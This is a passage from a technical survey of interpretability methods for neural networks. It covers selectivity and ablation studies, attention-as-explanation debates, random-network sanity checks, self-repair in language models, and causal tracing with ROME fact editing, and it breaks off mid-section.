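In a network that sorts photographs into classes, a neuron that is active only for cats looks like the part that recognizes cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They gave each unit a score:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and r is its average over all other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. The team then ablated units one at a time by setting their activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

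In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Munigety's ten name features in GPT-2 later showed a similar negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for whole classes, and they leave open whether the result holds for simpler features such as curves.

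Ablating one unit at a time can also miss redundant units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study that found no benefit from selectivity when it ablated single units, but did find one when it ablated units in groups. In another study it cites, ablating a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy barely changed.

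To avoid these problems, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that penalized selectivity in every layer except the output. On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity instead made every network worse. The experiments show that a network can do without selective units if it never learns them, but they don't establish whether an ordinary network uses its selective units, because the penalty produces a different network.

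*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked how selective a network's units were as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Within a few more passes it fell back in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last block of layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the final network clearly less accurate, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. Selective units in the early and middle layers of the finished network therefore seem to be left over from a stage when they were useful.

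That conclusion does not extend to the last block, where, throughout training, ablating the most selective units did more damage than ablating random ones. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, cites both studies as showing that selective neurons harm performance and are a remnant of early training. This claim is too general because selectivity was a poor guide to importance in layers far from the output but a good one near it, where the network needs class information to make its decision.

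Results for language are also mixed. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported that the activity of a single "sentiment neuron" in a text-prediction network closely tracked whether a review was positive. Another team later ablated the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos call the effect on performance "equivocal" in one of their 2020 papers and "minimal" in the other. Either way, the network could detect sentiment without the neuron.

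### Attention as explanation

Attention weights are easy to mistake for an explanation of the model's output, because the model computes them itself and they add up to 100%. Researchers who look at too few prompts may label a head "previous-token" when it often attends elsewhere. A more serious problem is that even an accurate attention pattern doesn't show whether the attended words affect the output.

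Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their tests used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions before an attention layer weighs the words. One of these networks rated a movie review negative, with an output of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a very different set of weights that emphasized words such as "was", and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

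Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second measure of importance, how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, had a similar correlation with attention in the BiLSTMs, from 0.08 to 0.47. This second correlation was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processes every word separately before averaging.

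This difference may arise because a BiLSTM mixes information from neighboring words into its activity at each position, so attention to the position of "waste" also takes in information about the words around it. The same applies to transformers. When a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 attends to "Mary", it reads a residual stream that nine earlier layers have added to. The name movers' attention patterns would therefore have been weak evidence without the further tests of what the heads write.

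Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and they proposed four tests. The simplest gives every word the same weight. If the network does as well as before, attention contributes little to the task, so it is not surprising that its weights fail to explain anything. The second test measures how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, which gives a baseline for judging how unusual an alternative set of weights is. The third freezes the weights from one trained model and uses them to guide a simpler one. The last trains a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention weights, instead of altering the weights for one input at a time.

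Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models whose attention weights reliably differed from the original model's, but those weights did poorly when used to guide the simpler model. This suggests that the original weights contained information about the words that the alternatives lacked, which weakens the strongest reading of Jain and Wallace's result. But it doesn't establish that the most attended word caused the prediction, because useful information about a word is only evidence of an association.

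*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered use saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose. Many of these methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. However, some saliency methods had already failed a test that researchers have since applied to other methods.

### Tests on random networks

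Researchers can test a method by running it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In a 2018 study that *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reviews, Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Many of the maps stayed nearly the same when the team randomized all the classifier's weights. They often resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The maps looked sensible because people also notice outlines first.

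Méloux and colleagues' *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares such results to a well-known demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 10,000 places at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

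Méloux and colleagues recorded the activity of a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from movie reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in that activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the activity also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

The comparison with the salmon is only partly apt, because the salmon had no information about the photographs, whereas a random network has information about its input. The network turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different patterns of activity. A probe can learn to link these patterns to sentiment, so its accuracy is real even though the network itself has not learned that link. Correcting for the number of tests would remove many of the chance correlations but not this problem.

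Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random versions of itself. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

They tried this with three kinds of probe and 20 random networks each:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
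- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers passed. Compared with guessing alone, the result would have looked much stronger.
- **Location of places:** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random versions kept the trained word codes. The final layers of the trained model passed.

With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. A trained network has to beat all 20 to pass, so a single lucky random network can make it fail. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers. The result does show that doing better than guessing is too weak a test.

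The choice of random network also determines what the test measures. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the trained word codes, as in the test on place names, tests whether the later layers added anything the codes did not already contain.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model described each feature from examples that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. The score was still meaningful, since it fell nearly to chance when the team replaced each word's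 embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared.

The score did not capture a difference in what the features responded to. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would. A feature in a random network can be correctly described as "active on the word 'bank'", so a high score shows that the description fits, not that the network learned the feature. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated the two in a one-layer transformer.

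In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed part of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomizing the model. They used trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In one version, the feature directions were random and the autoencoder learned only when to activate them.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
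|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even the last row, which involves an intervention, does not favor the trained features. However, one of the random versions is only partly random. Each of its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room for learning.

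Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity well using features other than those that generated it.

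### When covariation is good evidence

Covariation is more informative when the researcher controls the input. If two prompts differ in a single word and a component's activity differs between them, the word caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This shows that the input affects the component, but not that the component affects the output. Researchers can rule out a component for that pair without any ablation if its activity is exactly the same on both prompts. Copying the activity from one prompt to the other would change nothing, so the component cannot explain why the model answered them differently.

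An association is also more trustworthy when it holds under conditions where a coincidence would not. Examples include the words that tracked a BERT neuron in all four collections and the probes that beat every random network. Biderman and colleagues recommend looking across training as well. Their main example is induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as models get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Later work found that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights, which complicates the link. Matching timing is still only a correlation, and two abilities can appear together because both depend on a third. In a grammar study that Biderman and colleagues cite, researchers went beyond observing timing and changed when a model developed its internal representation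 of syntax. Its grammatical abilities shifted accordingly.

What a researcher predicts in advance also matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* gives an example of a weak hypothesis, that selective neurons should exist if selectivity is important. Finding such neurons does little to confirm this, because they could exist for other reasons. A stronger hypothesis is that ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. The paper also gives a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves across many neurons at once. In that case, ablating a direction spread over those neurons should do more damage than ablating any one of them.

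## How much removing a component changes the behavior

Ablation gives stronger evidence than covariation because the experimenter changes the component instead of waiting for it to change. If ablating a head eliminates the model's preference for "Mary", the head seems responsible for that preference, and the bigger the drop, the more responsible it seems. But ablating an important component may not change the behavior, and the behavior may disappear when the experimenter ablates a component with no special connection to it.

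### Why a large effect is convincing

People seem to judge whether something was a cause by imagining what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants watched 18 animations of ball A hitting ball B near a gate. One group rated whether A had caused B to go through the gate, and another rated whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. In an eye-tracking study, about a quarter of the rapid eye movements of people judging causation landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% for people who only judged where B had gone.

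An ablation performs the kind of removal that these participants had to imagine, which may partly explain why its results are so convincing. This is an inference from people's judgments about colliding balls, not from studies of researchers.

A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, so imagining either one removed does not explain why people blame the lightning. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed that people look for "portable" causes, which would tend to produce the effect in other circumstances too. Oxygen is a less portable cause of fire because it is present in many places that never burn. In Quillien's counterfactual effect size model, people imagine many ways an event could have gone and judge how strongly the candidate cause and the effect correlate across them.

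Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, added an account of which alternatives people imagine. They tend to imagine alternatives that are likely and also close to what happened:

chance of imagining an event = s × (1 if it happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × its ordinary probability

The value of s that best fitted the data was 0.73, so an event that happened but ordinarily has a 10% probability would occur in about 76% of the imagined versions. The strength of the cause is its average effect across these versions, multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. This equals the correlation between cause and effect if nothing influences both.

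In one experiment, a player drew one ball from each of four urns and won if at least three were colored. Two urns held one colored ball out of ten, and the other two held nine. The 37 participants first played ten rounds themselves, then saw another player draw four colored balls and win. No single draw was necessary for that win, because the other three colored balls would have been enough. Participants still gave every draw some credit. When they rated from 1 to 9 whether the player won because of a particular draw, the average was 6.45 for the unlikely draws and 5.35 for the likely ones.

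The effect size model predicts this order. With s at 0.73, the correlation with winning is about 0.43 for an unlikely draw and 0.22 for a likely one. A rival model, in which people weigh how necessary and how sufficient a cause was, predicts the opposite order. The sample was small, but the results of two further experiments, with 275 and 267 participants, also fit the effect size model better.

An experimenter who removed the four draws one at a time would have found no effect from any of them. Ablating a neural network's components one at a time can produce the same result.

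### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a behavior occurs whenever head A or head B is on. On a prompt where both are on, ablating only one changes nothing, but ablating both stops the behavior. This is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. Mueller warns that methods based on counterfactual dependence will systematically miss such causes.

Covariation does not miss them here. Suppose each head is independently on for half of all prompts. The behavior then occurs on 75% of prompts: always when A is on, and half the time when A is off. The difference is 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the head and 0.433 for the behavior, so the correlation is

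0.5 × 0.5 / 0.433 ≈ 0.58

Head B's activity has the same correlation with the behavior, so a researcher who looked only at activity would suspect that both heads cause it. Ablating the heads one at a time would lead the researcher to conclude that neither does.

The correlation can't distinguish a behavior that needs both heads from one that needs only either head, because each head's correlation with the behavior is 0.58 in both cases. Ablation can, because ablating just one head abolishes the behavior only if both are needed. The correlation also shrinks when the heads are rarely off. If either head suffices and each is on for 90% of prompts, it drops to 0.30.

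People judge such cases by more than the effect of removal. In another animation that Gerstenberg describes, ball A knocks ball B into ball E, which rolls through the gate. E would have gone in without B, but participants still gave B a fairly high share of responsibility. Gerstenberg concludes that people care about how an outcome came about as well as whether it would have happened. The model that explains the other animations well is less successful with overdetermined outcomes. If one ball knocks E through the gate just before another would have done so, participants give the first ball the highest possible ratings, although E would have gone through without it. The claim that head A put "Mary" into the answer is also about how the answer came about, so it can be true even if ablating A has no effect.

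A joint ablation reveals what the single ones miss. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behavior, ablating one has no effect, but ablating both removes the behavior. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect gives 1 − 0 − 0, or the whole behavior. It is hard to know which components to ablate together, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

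### Self-repair in language models

The name circuit in GPT-2 small closely resembles the two-head example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a logit difference of 2.57 for the intact model on its prompts. Ablating all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, lowered it only to 2.29. This 11% drop understates the name movers' contribution, because the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

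To check that the backups caused the recovery, the team ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by another 0.57.

Self-repair, in which later components make up for one that an experimenter has ablated, also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and by how much that logit dropped when they ablated the layer. Without self-repair, the drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers may need. In most layers and on most prompts the drop was smaller, and except in the late layers the two measures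 were only weakly related.

Later layers had changed their output in response to the ablation. In the team's examples, ablating one attention layer caused a slightly later one to contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups. The later layers compensated only partly, since ablations still lowered the score on average.

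*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to individual heads in several models. For each head, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was again imperfect.

A head can look like a backup that switched on after an ablation when it is only following its usual rule. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's lead and a later head always subtracts a third of whatever the name mover adds, leaving a net lead of 2. Ablating the name mover removes the 3, but the later head also stops subtracting 1, so the measured effect is 2. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, behave in roughly this way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that they account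 for 39% of the self-repair that follows the ablation of the name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of such a counterweight. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that strongly affected the verdict. Then they gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how much 81 later units contributed. The contribution of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears should do nothing at first and then jump. In 52 of the 68, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to the signal, as a counterweight's would. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same proportional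 change, and all seven were counterweights.

The results count against a sudden switch but are less conclusive about a general law. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs favor or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 units that moved with the signal may not hold elsewhere. They fitted straight lines at some signal strengths and tested them only at strengths in between, where another smooth curve might have predicted the results equally well. The account does fit one of Gong and colleagues' numbers. The backup name movers were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not dormant.

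A truly dormant backup would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that it can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of single components in the intact model. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them ablated, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by ordinary single ablation.

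They also tested whether any equally damaging ablation would have exposed the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they ablated these sets instead, the figure was 40%, somewhat worse than chance. So the growth in the backups' effect depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method requires the researcher to already know the main components. It was also much less accurate for other mechanisms, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

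Requiring every component to change the final answer can also hide the causes of intermediate features. An earlier study of how a small model continues a numbered list had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the answer, and found a chain of features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Mueller recommends including some of these local effects when the aim is to predict how a model will generalize, although including all of them would make the circuit too large to understand.

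### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Besides setting a component's output to zero or to its average, researchers can give it the value it had on another, randomly chosen input, which is called resample ablation. Ahmad and colleagues place all three on one scale. They compare a component's activity on two statements that differ only in whether they are true, take the midpoint between the two values, and define the dose of an ablation as

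dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (value on the opposite statement − value on this statement)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 replaces that information with the information from the opposite statement. For example, if a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, then on the true statement a dose of 1 keeps the activity at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2.

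| Ablation | Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean, if the average is 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, if the average is 5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Setting this neuron to zero reverses and doubles its signal on the true statement, and doubles it in the original direction on the false statement, rather than removing it. An experimenter who tested only true statements would greatly overestimate the neuron's importance, and one who tested only false statements might conclude that the neuron works against the right answer. Setting the neuron to its mean activity removes the signal only if that mean is midway between its activity on the two statements. When the two statements produce nearly equal activity, even a small difference between the mean and the midpoint is large compared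 with the signal.

In their headline result, Ahmad and colleagues report that the one or two main neurons in each model carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They measured this by giving the neurons their values from the opposite statement, which is a dose of −1 on the same scale. This adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, so removal alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

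Mueller considers zero ablation hard to justify unless a unit is normally zero, as sparse autoencoder features are. Resample ablation uses values that the component really takes, but the results depend on which inputs supply those values. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each original prompt and found that the ablated layer's direct effect vanished on average but varied considerably between replacements. Mean ablation avoids this variation, but it sets the component to a value that it may never take on a real input. If a claim about a component holds under only one of these three methods, it may depend more on the replacement value than on the component.

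### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

A well-chosen replacement value doesn't help if the experimenter inserts it at the wrong point in the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing program for ablating the heads of GPT-2 small. In each layer, the outputs of the 12 heads pass through the output projection, which mixes them before the layer adds them to the residual stream. The program set one-twelfth of the numbers to zero after the projection, when each number already contained contributions from all 12 heads, so it removed an arbitrary part of the mixture instead of a head. The correct method sets the head's own numbers to zero before the projection.

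Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt contains four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different under each method. A reader who saw only the faulty method's ranking could not have told that it was wrong.

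The choice of measure can hide an effect too. Huang also gave the model simple additions, where it never scored the right answer highest. Accuracy was already 0%, so no ablation could lower it. This floor effect would make every head look irrelevant to arithmetic. In the copying task, accuracy was 99.5%, although the right word typically had a probability of only about 44%. An ablation could cut that probability to 30% without changing any answers, as long as no other word became more likely. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which registers changes in both tasks.

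Using the corrected method and this measure, Huang tested whether the top heads had larger effects than heads chosen at random. Components that top a ranking do so partly by luck, so Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them again on another 100. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 more sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the top five.

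| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability | Range containing 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the top five heads. A drop of 0.412 means ablating one of these heads cut the right word's probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. These results are good evidence that the five heads matter for copying.

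The five heads are not necessarily copying heads. Four of them are in the first two layers, whose output every later layer can use, so ablating them could affect other tasks too. Ablating the five also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to the addition problems, by 0.27 on average. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27.4%. Addition is not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small cannot do it and gave the right answers a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700. A task that the model can do would be a fairer test of whether the damage is specific to copying.

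Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The faulty and corrected methods again gave almost completely different results, and ablating the top heads again had a larger effect than ablating either set of controls. This time, ablating the top heads also affected copying significantly more than addition. Huang used zero ablation throughout and did not check the results with mean or resample ablation.

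### Damage to one task or to every task

A random control shows whether a component matters more than others of its kind. To show that it matters specifically for one behavior, the experimenter also has to ablate components that matter for other behaviors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) does this for six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

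They used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, that estimate the effect of patching each component. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, and another from individual MLP neurons.

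In one study, researchers measured consistency by calculating how much of each example's top 10% of components belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set the circuit's components to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on its task. They then subtracted the average drop on that same task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits instead.

| Circuit made of | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
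|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type on every task except one about Boolean logic, where the difference was small. But ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. Comparing the addition circuit only with random components would have given good evidence that it mattered for addition, but wouldn't have revealed that it mattered just as much for science questions.

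The circuits largely consist of the same components. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits found by EAP-IG shared 17 components, of which 14 were whole MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

A specificity score near zero would mean little if both ablations had pushed accuracy as low as it could go. Li and Subramani's other results make it less likely that this explains the whole pattern. When they compared two tasks' circuits and ablated only the components found in one of them, accuracy usually fell as much on other tasks as on that circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The main conclusions also held when they used mean ablation.

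Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but they covered less than 5% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example, so they describe the task poorly. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features in one model and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The shared components can still be causes. Like the oxygen in a forest fire, they are necessary but not specific to one case. A researcher who studies only one task won't see that other tasks need these components too, so the large effect of ablating a general-purpose component makes it look like the explanation of that task. Li and Subramani also suggest that reuse may be how models generalize, in which case the shared components deserve study in their own right.

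### Removing any combination of unimportant parts

A claim that some components cause a behavior implies that the rest do not matter. Researchers usually test this by ablating the rest all at once, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured the faithfulness of the name circuit. But this tests only one of the 2^118 combinations in which the 118 heads outside that circuit can be ablated. The behavior might persist when all of them are ablated but change when only some are.

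Ablating components together can hide their effects if those effects cancel. If one head adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 5, ablating both leaves the logit difference unchanged, and a researcher might conclude that neither head matters. Ablating either one alone would change it by 5.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter requirement. An experimenter should be able to remove any subset of the supposedly unimportant parts, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. The two heads that cancel each other out would both fail this test, so they would have to count as important.

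Suppose heads A and B can each produce the behavior without the other. Removing either one alone leaves the behavior intact, so single ablations suggest that neither matters. Researchers can avoid this mistake by requiring that the behavior survive when all the components labeled unimportant are removed together. Removing both A and B abolishes the behavior, so at least one must be labeled important. Researchers could still meet the requirement by labeling only one of them important and missing the other.

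Bushnaq and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces that the model uses, and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter at each position in a text. On average, 205 pieces, or about 2%, mattered at each position. It was impossible to test removing every combination of the others, so during training they removed random combinations and also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly adjusts the removals to do as much damage as possible.

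The researchers then used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original predictions under increasingly long searches. KL divergence is 0 when the predictions are unchanged.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random removals did little harm, raising the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84. Removals chosen by a 20-step search did more harm, although the model could still produce partly sensible text. With 160 steps, the search found combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal completely changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to survive every possible search, and how long a search it should survive is still an open question.

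## When inserting an activation produces the behavior

Making a behavior appear looks like stronger proof than stopping it, because an ablation that stops a behavior may only have broken something that many tasks need. A model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so if it answers "Seattle" only after an experimenter inserts an activation, general disruption is unlikely to explain the answer. The inserted activation also resembles the "portable" causes in Quillien's account, although the experiments that support the account did not involve patching.

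Inserting an activation that produces the behavior shows only that the activation can produce it. The model may normally produce the behavior another way. Success is also much less informative if the experimenter searched for an activation that would produce "Seattle" than if they copied one from another run, which might easily have failed.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses three runs:

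1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record its activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the codes for the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy clean activity back in at one token and layer.

The effect of the restored activity is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

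The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activity in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

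From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by changing the model's weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats part of an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the MLP's average activity at the end of "Space Needle". The value is an output that makes the model answer "Paris", which ROME finds by optimization. The edit then changes what the MLP writes:

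new output = old output + match × (desired output − old output for the key)

Match is 1 for the key itself and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on virtually every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found large effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

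Later work narrowed both halves of that conclusion. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME reliably changes the exact association it targets but does much worse on tests that reverse the statement or use a synonym. Meng and colleagues had already noted that editing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The 2024 paper also found that the traces for many individual facts lack the pattern seen in the average.

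The layer that causal tracing identifies can even change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but they are evidence against treating the traced layer as where the model stores a fact.

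### Does the traced layer predict where editing works?

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that the model stores in layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

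For each fact and layer, they calculated how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored. They then edited the fact at each of nine layers and gave the edit a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

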